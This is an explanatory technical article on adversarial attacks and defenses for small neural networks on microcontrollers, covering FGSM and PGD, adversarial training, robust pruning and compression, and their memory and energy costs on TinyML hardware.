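# Adversarial training and attack detection for machine-learning models on microcontrollers

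## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the budgets of a microcontroller

Tiny machine learning, or TinyML, is machine learning on microcontrollers and similar devices that draw from around one milliwatt to tens of milliwatts. A microcontroller is a cheap single-chip computer with a small amount of built-in memory and usually no operating system such as Linux. Doorbells, wearables and factory sensors contain them. A small neural network on such a chip can recognize a spoken command in background noise, or detect a person stepping in front of a camera, without sending data to a server.

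Like much larger networks, these networks can misclassify an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered. Such an input is called an adversarial example. The main defense is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Developers often add a detector, which flags suspicious inputs while the device is running. Both methods come from work on full-size networks, and a microcontroller has very little room for either.

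### Memory and power

Flash is the chip's permanent memory. It holds the program and the network's weights, the numbers that training settles. SRAM is the working memory, and it holds the intermediate values, or activations, that each layer of the network passes to the next. Banbury, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *MicroNets*, designed a family of networks for three commodity chips:

| Microcontroller | Processor | SRAM | Flash | Power | Price |
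|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F446RE | Arm Cortex-M4 | 128 KB | 0.5 MB | 0.1 W | $3 |
| STM32F746ZG | Arm Cortex-M7 | 320 KB | 1 MB | 0.3 W | $5 |
| STM32F767ZI | Arm Cortex-M7 | 512 KB | 2 MB | 0.3 W | $8 |

The mobile phone in the same comparison has 4 GB of memory and draws about 8 W.

*MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of TinyML, which is inference (running a trained network on an input) on less than a milliwatt. Even the smallest chip in the table draws a hundred times that. Idle time accounts for much of the gap. A chip that runs at 100 mW for 100 ms every ten seconds averages 1 mW if it draws almost nothing in between. For a battery-powered device, the energy used per inference therefore matters more than the power drawn while the chip is busy.

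SRAM usually runs out before flash does, because it has to hold each layer's output, which can be much larger than the layer's weights. For example, a convolutional layer might apply 16 filters of 3×3 pixels to a color image of 32×32 pixels, with every number stored in one byte. Its weights take 3 × 3 × 3 × 16 = 432 bytes. Its output has one value per filter at every pixel, so it takes 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 bytes. If the image is 96×96 instead, the weights still take 432 bytes, but the output takes 147,456, which is more than the entire SRAM of the STM32F446RE. The layer's input also has to stay in memory until the output is finished. The software cannot keep activations in flash, even if there is space left there.

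The same thing happens to whole networks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Tiny Machine Learning*, compared the needs of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, with the limits of the STM32F746. Even with each number stored in one byte, the network needs 3.4 times the chip's flash and 5.3 times its SRAM. They also compared a wide version of MobileNetV2 with ResNet-50, an older and heavier network of similar accuracy. The wide version has 4.2 times fewer parameters, but its peak memory is 2.3 times larger, so removing weights does not by itself make a network fit.

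MLPerf Tiny, the benchmark that Banbury, Reddi and colleagues describe, supplies the standard models for comparing TinyML hardware. More than 50 organizations from industry and academia worked on it. Each of its four tasks has a reference network and an accuracy target. *MLonMCU* (2023), which presents a benchmarking tool, adds the memory that a complete program needs in its baseline configuration:

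| Task | Network | Model file | Target | Program in flash | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | DS-CNN | 52.5 KB | 90% | 143 kB | 37 kB |
| Visual wake words (is a person in view?) | MobileNetV1 | 325 KB | 80% | 416 kB | 337 kB |
| Image classification (CIFAR-10, ten classes) | ResNet | 96 KB | 85% | 183 kB | 69 kB |
| Anomaly detection in machine sounds | Autoencoder | 270 KB | 0.85 AUC | 345 kB | 21 kB |

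(AUC measures how well a score separates normal from abnormal sounds; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.)

The autoencoder is the exception to the rule about activations. Its layers connect every input to every output, so a layer with 640 inputs and 128 outputs has 81,920 weights but produces only 128 values. The person-detection network is at the other extreme, and in the tests for *SMaLL* (2023), a software framework, it did not fit into the 256 KB of SRAM on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE board.

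Working-memory figures depend heavily on the software, though. Lin and colleagues ran one person-detection network on the same chip with two programs. The network needed 163 KB of working memory under TensorFlow Lite Micro, the most common software for running networks on microcontrollers, and 59 KB under TinyEngine, which comes from their own project. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020) lists 81.79 kB for its own reference model on the visual wake words task. The figures also depend on the chip. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) reports that the medium-sized MicroNets keyword model uses 112 KB on one microcontroller and 152 KB on another, a large enough difference to determine whether the model runs on a chip with 128 KB.

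### Eight-bit integers

Networks get this small partly through quantization, which stores and computes their numbers in fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers (int8) instead of 32-bit floating point. This shrinks weights and activations to a quarter of their size. In *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025) estimate that an int8 multiplication uses about a twentieth of the energy of its floating-point equivalent. A developer can quantize a network after training (post-training quantization) or simulate the rounding during training (quantization-aware training).

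The conversion from a real number x to an integer q is

q = round(x / s) + z

The scale s is the width of one integer step in real units, and the zero-point z is the integer that stands for real zero. The software then clamps q to the int8 range of −128 to 127. Converting q back to real units gives x ≈ s(q − z).

Suppose the values in a layer run from −2.0 to 3.1. Int8 divides this range into 255 steps, so the scale is s = 5.1 / 255 = 0.02, and a zero point of z = −28 maps the endpoints to −128 and 127. To quantize 0.737, we compute 0.737 / 0.02 = 36.85, round it to 37, and add z to get q = 37 − 28 = 9. Converting back gives 0.02 × (9 + 28) = 0.74, an error of 0.003.

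Rounding during quantization can cancel small perturbations and amplify larger ones. Raising 0.737 to 0.747 leaves q at 9, so the change disappears. Raising it to 0.752 moves q to 10, which represents 0.76, so a change of 0.015 becomes one of 0.02. Costa and Pinto (2024) report both effects in *David and Goliath*, which tests attacks and defenses on quantized networks for microcontrollers.

### How an attacker builds an adversarial example

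A network with weights θ receives an input x whose correct label is y. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the network assigns the correct label a low probability. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the network misclassify x + δ. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could substitute a different picture, so the perturbation budget ε sets the largest change allowed to any single input value (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε).

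A common budget for images is 8/255. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it lets the attacker change each value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the full range. *Breaking TinyML* (2026), a study of attacks on quantized MLPerf Tiny models, treats 8/255 as the standard for hardware tests. Storing the image in 8 bits does not remove a perturbation of this size, because each brightness step is one integer step.

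Such a small change can matter because it acts on every input value at once. A 32×32 color image has 3,072 values. A very simple network might multiply each value by a weight of about 0.01 in magnitude and add up the results. Changing one value by 8/255 would move the total by about 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 by that amount, each in the direction that increases the error, would move it by about 0.96. Real networks are not linear, but for small input changes they often behave enough like this for the attack to work.

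The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies that idea directly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL to determine whether raising each input value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so nearly every value moves by the full ε toward a higher loss. This requires only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

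xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The clip operation limits every value to the range from x − ε to x + ε, where x is always the original input, and to the range of valid pixel values. Clipping around the previous step would let the perturbation exceed the budget. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and may repeat the search from several such points. PGD takes more computation than FGSM but finds stronger examples, because the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the loss a few steps away.

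Both methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the model. Costa and Pinto distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the architecture and all the parameters, including the scales and zero-points of a quantized network. A gray-box attacker sees only the probability that the network assigns to each class. A black-box attacker sees only the final decision. Gray-box and black-box attackers can still query the network with many slightly different inputs and work out from the outputs which way to change the input.

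In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another, hoping that the two make similar mistakes. *Breaking TinyML* built a stand-in model, ran FGSM and PGD on it with 1,000 test samples, and then tried the resulting examples on int8 hardware and on full-precision versions. Transfer also matters on microcontrollers because TensorFlow Lite Micro's int8 format does not permit an exact gradient calculation. Costa and Pinto therefore ran their white-box attacks on the floating-point version of each network and transferred the examples to the int8 version. An int8 model can look robust merely because the attack has no useful gradient to follow, a problem known as gradient masking.

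Relying on the model staying secret is unwise, because the weights are in the flash of a device that an attacker can often pick up and take home. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored the threats to such devices on a standard ten-point severity scale. Reading out the memory scored 4.6 and adversarial examples 4.2, both medium. They assumed physical access for both, but rated the memory attack low in complexity and adversarial examples high. An attacker who reads out the memory first may well have white-box knowledge of the model when crafting adversarial examples.

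Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when attacked within a stated budget. If a model gets 870 of 1,000 test images right, and 430 of them right after PGD at 8/255, its clean accuracy is 87% and its robust accuracy is 43%. Robust accuracy means little without the attack and the budget. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack within that budget, since a better attack might make the model misclassify some of the 430.

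### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimize over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can produce for an input x with label y, so it represents a perfect attacker who knows the current weights. E is the expected value over the data the network will receive. In practice, the developer replaces it with an average over small batches of training examples. The outer minimization is training itself, which adjusts θ to reduce that average.

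Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so the developer approximates it with an attack. For each batch, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to classify the resulting images correctly. Each update changes the network slightly, so the program has to generate new adversarial examples for the next batch. According to Costa and Pinto, early versions used FGSM for the inner step and mixed clean and adversarial images. In 2024 they still described the PGD version, which dates from 2018, as the state of the art.

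If the inner attack is weak, the network learns to resist the perturbations that this attack finds, but worse ones may remain within the budget. The guarantee also depends on ε, because training with ε = 8/255 does not reward the network for resisting a change of 16/255.

### Paying before deployment or on every inference

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training because each PGD step needs its own passes through the network. A workstation or data center does this work before the device leaves the factory. A microcontroller could hardly run it. Lin and colleagues found that even ordinary training of MobileNetV2 needed 6.9 times as much memory as inference, because the program must keep every layer's activations for the backward pass.

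If the architecture is unchanged, an adversarially trained model has the same layers and number of weights as the original, but different weight values. It therefore needs the same flash, SRAM, running time and energy. Some loss of accuracy is likely, since Costa and Pinto's adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images than the originals. A developer who widens the network to make up for that loss increases its use of these resources.

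Input filters and detectors, by contrast, may need little or no retraining of the main network, but their code and any weights occupy flash, their intermediate values occupy SRAM, and they use energy on every input. Feature Squeezing, a simple example, reduces the color depth of the image and smooths it, classifies both the original and the simplified version, and flags the input if the two results differ by more than a threshold. This takes two inferences per image, plus the smoothing. Pixel Defend puts a second, generative network in front of the classifier to clean the image. Huckelberry and colleagues rule out Pixel Defend for this class of device, but call for measurements of power and memory on real devices before deciding on Feature Squeezing.

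By a rough calculation, a filter that doubles the work per input halves battery life. If a chip draws 30 mW and needs 100 ms for one inference, each inference uses 3 mJ. A coin cell rated at 225 mAh and 3 V stores 0.225 × 3 × 3,600 = 2,430 J, enough for 810,000 inferences, or about 94 days at one every ten seconds. That agrees with the "months, if not years" that *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022) gives for a Cortex-M4 on a coin cell. With the filter, each input uses 6 mJ, and the same cell lasts for 405,000 inputs, or about 47 days.

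The assumption that doubling the work doubles the energy is well supported. Banbury and colleagues measured 400 randomly generated networks for *MicroNets* and found that a given chip draws almost the same power whichever one it runs. Energy therefore depends almost entirely on running time, which rose in proportion to the number of operations. The rest of the example is optimistic because it leaves out the sensor, the radio and the current the chip draws while asleep, and because a real cell delivers less than its rated capacity under heavy load.

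The 3 mJ figure is a convenient middle value. Lin and colleagues list 479 mJ for one inference of a MicroNets person-detection network on the STM32F746, which would drain the coin cell after about 5,000 images. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) cites 35 µJ for keyword spotting on the Syntiant NDP120, a chip built specifically for neural networks. At that rate, the same cell would last for about 69 million inferences. A detector that drastically shortens one product's battery life could therefore have no noticeable effect on another's.

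The MLPerf Tiny ResNet program takes 183 kB of flash and 69 kB of working memory, which is a little over a third of the flash and more than half of the SRAM on the STM32F446RE. A second network of the same size would add about 96 KB of flash, which fits. A filter that runs before or after the classifier can reuse the same region of SRAM, so peak use need not double. A detector that reads the classifier's internal representations must either process each layer's output before it is overwritten or keep a copy, because the software normally overwrites an output once the next layers have used it. One copy of the 32×32×16 output from the earlier example takes 16 KB of the roughly 59 KB of SRAM that remain, and the sensor buffers and the rest of the application also need space there. The person-detection network leaves no SRAM free on this chip.

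Standard benchmark results are of little use for judging either kind of defense. MLPerf Tiny's targets cover only clean accuracy. Under the 2021 rules, its stricter "closed" division also prohibits retraining, so an adversarially trained ResNet could not enter even though it runs exactly as fast as the original. Banbury and colleagues designed the benchmark to exclude processing before and after the model, which would include a filter in front of the network. However, *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (2025) objects that the measured energy includes some of those phases anyway. Determining a filter's overhead therefore requires measuring the whole path from sensor reading to decision, once with the filter and once without.

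## Pruning a network while training it adversarially

Adversarial training does not make a network larger, but a network that fits on a microcontroller may be too small to benefit much from it. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class. Ordinary training has to get each training image into the correct region, while adversarial training has to get everything within ε of the image into that region too. This usually requires a more intricate boundary, which takes more weights to represent. One solution is to train a large network adversarially, then prune it by removing weights or whole filters until it fits.

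### Do robust networks have to be larger?

In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) cite earlier work suggesting that a network for handwritten digits may have to be four times as large to be strongly robust. Their own results on CIFAR-10 also support this. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, at full width and with one sixteenth of the filters in every layer. With ordinary training, the narrow version lost about 11 points of clean accuracy (94.8% to 84.2%). With adversarial training, it lost about 26 points of clean accuracy (82.7% to 57.2%) and 15 points of robust accuracy (49.3% to 34.4%).

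Without defenses, small networks also seem somewhat easier to attack than larger ones, though the evidence is thin. *TinyML has a Security Problem*, a project report by Saha, Pahwa and Ammar, tested 10 TinyML models and 13 larger ones with FGSM and PGD on image recognition, keyword spotting and activity recognition. Each model's score was the share of its predictions that the attack left unchanged, whether or not they were right, so one small model scored 78% with a test accuracy of only 72%. The TinyML models scored 4.4 to 11.4 points lower than the larger ones under FGSM and 1.0 to 10.9 points lower under PGD, but the report found no significant correlation between size and score across the three tasks.

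Their second experiment is more directly relevant to capacity. They searched automatically for architectures that fit particular microcontrollers, with and without a term rewarding resistance to FGSM. For the STM32F746ZG, adding the term raised the score from 20% to 44% and the network's size from 44 kB to 101 kB. The searches for two other boards also produced larger networks with the term. All of these networks still fit their boards, but FGSM is a weak test, and the larger networks may have scored better partly for other reasons.

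### Adversarial training with a limit on size

Ye and colleagues keep the min-max problem of adversarial training and add a size limit for every layer i:

θᵢ ∈ Sᵢ

Here θᵢ is the weights of layer i, and Sᵢ is the set of weight settings that satisfy the layer's limit. If the limit is eight filters, Sᵢ contains every setting in which at most eight filters are non-zero. Gradient descent cannot enforce the limit on its own, because the number of non-zero filters changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

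The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) gets around this by keeping two copies of the weights. The training program adjusts θ freely, while the second copy, z, always respects the limit. A third set of numbers, u, accumulates the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

1. Run PGD against the current θ. Then update θ to reduce the loss on the resulting adversarial examples plus a penalty, (ρ/2) Σ ‖θᵢ − zᵢ + uᵢ‖², where ρ sets the strength of the penalty.
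2. Set zᵢ to the closest point in Sᵢ to θᵢ + uᵢ. For filters, this means adding up the squares of the values in each filter, keeping the filters with the largest sums and setting the rest to zero.
3. Add θᵢ − zᵢ to uᵢ.

Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.9 and −0.4, and the limit is one nonzero weight. In the first round, z keeps the 0.9 and replaces the −0.4 with zero, so u for the smaller weight becomes −0.4. If that weight has little effect on the adversarial loss, the penalty pushes it toward zero over the following rounds, and deleting it at the end does no harm. If changing it would sharply raise the loss, it stays near −0.4, and u reaches about −0.8 after the second round. In the third round, θ + u is about −1.2, which is larger in magnitude than 0.9, so z keeps the smaller weight and drops the larger one. Deleting the smallest weight after ordinary training would have removed the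 −0.4 in both cases.

### Pruned networks against small networks trained from scratch

Ye and colleagues compared networks of different widths, which they describe with a factor w. At w = 16 their ResNet is the full ResNet-18, and at w = 1 each layer has a sixteenth as many filters. Removing a filter also removes an input channel from the next layer, so pruning from w = 16 to w = 1 leaves only about one weight in 256. For CIFAR-10 they trained and tested with PGD at ε = 8/255, using 10 steps. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent:

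| Width w | Ordinary training | Adversarial training from scratch | Pruned from twice the width | Pruned from w = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2 / 0 | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.5 / 37.9 | 64.2 / 38.0 |
| 2 | 87.1 / 0 | 71.2 / 42.5 | 73.2 / 43.1 | 71.8 / 42.9 |
| 4 | 91.9 / 0 | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.1 / 45.5 | 78.9 / 47.2 |
| 8 | 93.1 / 0 | 77.3 / 47.3 | 81.8 / 48.0 | 81.8 / 48.0 |
| 16 | 94.8 / 0 | 82.7 / 49.3 | – | – |

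Pruning beats training from scratch at every width, but the advantage in robust accuracy is often small. It is about 3.5 points at w = 1 and less than one point at w = 2. Ye and colleagues don't report how much these results vary across repeated runs, so differences under a point could be due to chance. For a target of w = 1, pruning from w = 2 works as well as pruning from the full ResNet-18 and takes much less computation to train.

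They make the much stronger claim that a small network trained from scratch cannot be both accurate and robust. Their evidence comes mainly from small convolutional networks on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3. Adversarial training from scratch at w = 1 gave 11.35% accuracy, both clean and robust. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are ones, so the network had almost certainly learned to answer "1" to everything. A network of the same size pruned from w = 4 reached 96.2% clean and 89.4% robust accuracy.

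The small network has enough capacity to be robust, because the pruned network has the same architecture. Training from scratch failed to find the robust weights. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing the initial weights with each of three training algorithms, running each combination ten times. Nineteen of the 21 combinations collapsed to 11.35% accuracy in every run. In one of the other two, only one of the ten runs succeeded, and the average over all ten was 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust accuracy. If the other nine runs all scored 11.35%, the successful run must have reached about 94.7% clean and 88.1% robust accuracy, which is close to the pruned network's results. Ye and colleagues call the results of both exceptions much worse than pruning, but they seem to be comparing averages that include the failed runs.

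They also started some small networks from the initial weights of a larger one. This often failed too, but a w = 4 network initialized from w = 8 reached 98.6% clean and 94.7% robust accuracy, compared with 98.9% and 94.3% for pruning. So "cannot" is too strong, but their results do support the narrower claim that adversarial training of a very small network is unreliable and that pruning a somewhat larger one is a good way to avoid the failures.

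ADMM is not always necessary either. Pruning the ResNet after adversarial training reduced its accuracy to 10% (chance level) in almost every case, but a further round of adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy. This simpler procedure matched ADMM when pruning from w = 2 to w = 1 (64.4% clean, 38.1% robust). When pruning from w = 16 to w = 1, it was about 4 points worse on clean images and 2 points worse under attack. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Compressed NNs* (2024) also leaves the adversarial step until after compression, to save training time.

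None of the adversarially trained ResNets, including the full ResNet-18, reaches the 85% clean accuracy that MLPerf Tiny requires on CIFAR-10, although an ordinary network with w = 2 does.

### Kilobytes, channels and scattered zeros

With the standard layer layout of ResNet-18, the w = 2 network has about 175,000 weights. In int8 these take 175 kB, compared with 11.2 MB for the full-width network, and fit in the STM32F446RE's 0.5 MB of flash. The w = 2 network also needs less working memory. Its early layers each produce eight channels of 32×32 values, or 8,192 bytes. The same layers in the full network produce 64 channels, or 65,536 bytes, so one input and one output of that size would fill all 128 KB of the chip's SRAM.

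The computation per image falls even more, because the number of multiplications in a convolution is proportional to its input channels times its output channels. Most layers therefore need 8 × 8 = 64 times fewer multiplications. Running time on these chips is roughly proportional to the number of operations, so time and energy should fall by a similar factor. However, the accuracy figures come from floating-point networks, so a developer would have to test the int8 version again.

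All these savings depend on structured pruning, which removes whole filters or channels. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 filters and 3×3 kernels has 36,864 weights, which take 36,864 bytes in int8. If 90% of the weights are zero, ordinary software still stores each zero in a byte and multiplies by it, so the layer takes the same flash, SRAM and time as before.

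Sparse storage keeps only the 3,686 non-zero weights and their positions. With a two-byte position for each one-byte weight, the layer takes about 11 kB, so removing 90% of the weights makes it 3.3 times smaller rather than ten times. At 50% zeros, this format takes 55 kB, which is more than the original. It saves memory only when more than two-thirds of the weights are zero. At 90% zeros, replacing the positions with one bit per weight to mark the non-zero ones reduces the total to 8.3 kB.

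Speed is harder to recover because the program has to look up each nonzero weight's position and fetch the matching activation, which takes longer per multiplication than reading neighboring values in order. In *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey and benchmark of these methods, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) say that scattered zeros give only a limited speedup on ordinary hardware without dedicated support. No storage format for the weights reduces the SRAM needed for activations, because the layer still has 64 output channels.

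Structured pruning usually loses more accuracy because it has far fewer choices of what to remove. Ye and colleagues tried both kinds on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Unstructured pruning kept the most clean and robust accuracy in both networks, and filter pruning kept the least. Much of the research on robust pruning reports its best results for unstructured pruning, which is the least useful kind on a microcontroller.

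### Three kinds of compression under one limit

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, combined pruning with two other ways of shrinking a network. Their method, ATMC (adversarially trained model compression), writes the weight matrix of each layer as

W = UV + C

The product of U and V approximates W, and C corrects the error. If W has a lot of repeated structure, U and V can represent it with fewer non-zero values than W contains. ATMC sets one limit, k, on the total number of non-zero values in all the network's U, V and C matrices. Ordinary pruning is the special case in which UV is zero and C holds the remaining weights.

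For quantization, ATMC allows each matrix at most 2ᵇ distinct non-zero values, or 256 if b = 8. It chooses these values by clustering the weights, with one extra cluster fixed at zero. The training program again keeps two copies of the weights, one limited in how many weights are non-zero and the other in how many distinct non-zero values they take. ADMM brings the two copies closer together while the network trains on adversarial examples generated by PGD.

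Gui and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-34, with 21 million weights. The clean and robust accuracies below, in percent, are for training and testing with PGD at ε = 8/255:

| Weights kept | Adversarial training, then pruning and adversarial fine-tuning | Limit on non-zero weights during adversarial training | ATMC, 32-bit | ATMC, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
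| 0.5% | 73.0 / 45.7 | 75.6 / 48.1 | 75.7 / 48.8 | 74.9 / 48.1 |
| 0.1% | 55.1 / 34.0 | 55.6 / 35.3 | 56.8 / 36.1 | 55.9 / 35.3 |

Most of the improvement at 0.5% comes from enforcing the limit during adversarial training. ATMC's factorization adds about one point at most. Reducing stored values from 32 bits to 8 makes each one a quarter of the size and lowers robust accuracy by less than one point. Pruning without adversarial training often preserved clean accuracy well but left the networks highly vulnerable to PGD.

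Rounding weights after training, rather than during it, lowers robust accuracy more when the network is very sparse. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Gui and colleagues compared 8-bit ATMC with a 32-bit ATMC network that they rounded to evenly spaced 8-bit values after training. The network rounded after training had robust accuracy only one percentage point lower when 1% of the weights were left, but five points lower (35.3% versus 40.3%) when 0.1% were left.

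Half a percent of ResNet-34 is about 106,000 values, which take up 106 kB at 8 bits each, compared with 85 MB for the full network. But Gui and colleagues count only the values and the table of quantization levels, not the position of each value in the network. Two bytes of position for each value would bring the total to about 319 kB. The 8-bit numbers are indices into a table of unevenly spaced values, whereas the int8 arithmetic in standard microcontroller software assumes even spacing, so a program would have to look up each weight before using it. Multiplying U by V in advance would avoid some of this work but could turn many of the zeros into nonzero values. Gui and colleagues say that developers could replace the limit with one on whole channels or on operations, and a microcontroller would need a limit of that kind.

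### The same attacks for every method

By 2024 researchers had proposed many more ways of pruning robust networks. Piras and colleagues found 26 and noted that the published results were hard to compare. Only nine of the 26 papers reported results against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that adjusts its own settings and usually finds more adversarial examples than PGD alone. Three reported results against PGD with fewer than ten steps.

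Piras and colleagues obtained usable code for 11 methods and produced 168 pruned networks from two architectures (ResNet-18 and VGG-16) and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN). They tested them all with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The table shows some of the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, as clean and robust accuracy in percent. RADMM is their name for the method of Ye and colleagues.

| Method | Before pruning | 90% unstructured | 99% unstructured | 90% structured |
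|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 79.1 / 44.4 | 80.5 / 43.7 | 71.2 / 37.2 | 70.5 / 37.3 |
| HYDRA | 79.3 / 46.9 | 76.7 / 43.3 | 72.2 / 38.8 | – |
| HARP | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.4 / 45.4 | 83.1 / 45.5 | 77.9 / 41.6 |
| FlyingBird | – | 80.7 / 46.5 | 75.4 / 42.0 | – |
| TwinRep | – | 76.4 / 42.9 | 65.0 / 36.1 | 78.4 / 44.3 |

HYDRA, published in 2020, starts from an adversarially trained network and gives each weight an importance score. It adjusts the scores to reduce the adversarial loss, removes the weights with the lowest scores, and fine-tunes the rest adversarially. HYDRA can therefore keep a small weight if the network's robustness depends on it. The original version also trained on extra data, which Piras and colleagues left out to make the comparison fair.

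HARP extends the idea by also learning how much to remove from each layer. FlyingBird removes and restores weights during adversarial training, and also lets the proportion removed vary between layers. Only these two methods exceeded 40% robust accuracy with 99% of the weights removed. RADMM and HYDRA remove the same proportion from every layer, which probably explains much of the gap. To check, Piras and colleagues took the simplest rule, deleting the smallest weights, and added a formula that takes little computation to divide the cuts among layers. At 99% sparsity, this raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 from 30.0% to 37.0%, almost level with RADMM.

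The retest also suggests that earlier papers overstated robustness. Piras and colleagues' results were 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than published PGD figures for the same or similar sparsity. TwinRep's published figure for ResNet-18 at 90% unstructured sparsity, for example, was 49.3%, against 42.9% in the retest. The stronger attack probably accounts for much of the gap, but some may come from retraining. Piras and colleagues had trouble reproducing two methods, falling around 5 and 15 points short.

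The structured column matters most for microcontrollers. TwinRep leads it, losing only 1.3 points of robust accuracy between 50% and 90% sparsity. It writes each weight as the product of two trained numbers, which tends to shrink unimportant weights so that removing them does little damage. Structured pruning usually gives worse results than unstructured pruning, but TwinRep was the exception, with its structured network doing slightly better than its unstructured one at 90% sparsity. Only four of the 11 methods had usable code for structured pruning, and the benchmark measures accuracy but does not time the networks on a device.

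Testing at a single perturbation budget, ε, can also hide differences between methods. When Piras and colleagues varied ε for the three leading unstructured pruning methods, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA against large ones. A developer might therefore reasonably choose a method based on the size of the perturbations they expect.

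Jung and Song (2025), in *Two Is Better than One*, prune one base network in several ways and combine the resulting sub-networks. The number of sub-networks they run depends on the input. They report better robustness than existing adversarial pruning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and inference up to 1.86 times faster. A microcontroller would have to store all the sub-networks in flash, and a product with a fixed deadline would have to allow time for inputs that need most of them.

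### Stacking quantization, pruning and clustering

When memory is short, developers usually combine several reductions. Halving the width of a network removes about three-quarters of its weights, and int8 makes each remaining weight four times smaller. Clustering can shrink them further by replacing the weights with a few shared values. With 16 values, each weight needs only a four-bit index. Together these steps reduce the memory the weights need by a factor of about 32. If each step also separately reduced robust accuracy, little of that accuracy might remain.

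At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik tested quantization, pruning and clustering, singly and in combination, on networks intended for microcontrollers (*The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). They trained and tested the networks on adversarial examples generated with FGSM and PGD. The reductions generally lowered robustness, but combining them was no worse than applying them individually. Some techniques could improve resistance to small perturbations.

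This is encouraging and fits the ATMC results, in which adding 8-bit quantization to heavy pruning lowered robust accuracy by less than a point. But it isn't guaranteed for every combination. On SVHN, late rounding did noticeably worse than joint training once Gui and colleagues had removed 99.9% of the weights. Even when a combination does no worse than an individual technique, that technique still causes some loss, which a developer would have to measure for the network in question.

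Evidence on compression without adversarial training is more mixed. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed some studies that found pruning reduced robustness and others that found it improved robustness. The two main studies reporting an improvement retrained their networks after pruning, but neither tested them with PGD. Ye and colleagues' ordinary ResNets scored 0% under PGD at every width, so a modest improvement against weaker attacks would not make pruning a defense by itself.

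## Making adversarial training cheaper to run

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each weight update. PGD makes a forward and a backward pass at each of its K steps to compute a gradient, so adversarial training needs K pairs of passes to build an adversarial batch and one more pair to learn from it. With seven steps, an update takes eight pairs, or about eight times the computation of ordinary training. When a network is pruned during adversarial training, the same multiple applies to the larger, unpruned network.

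Counting operations instead of passes gives a somewhat lower figure. In a convolutional layer, the backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's inputs and another for its weights, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass. An attack changes only the image, so it can skip the weight gradients. One attack step therefore takes about as much computation as two inferences, and one weight update takes about as much as three. Seven-step training takes the equivalent of 7 × 2 + 3 = 17 inferences per image, about 5.7 times the 3 needed for ordinary training.

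### Training with a single step

A single FGSM step reduces the count to two pairs of passes per update. Researchers had largely dismissed this method because the networks it produced resisted FGSM but failed under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it by starting each attack from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. They trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

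| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

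In Wong and colleagues' own experiments, PGD training did 4.6 points better than their best single-step run. They call the single-step method as effective as PGD training, which is true if it is compared with the 45.8% that an earlier paper reported for PGD on a different network.

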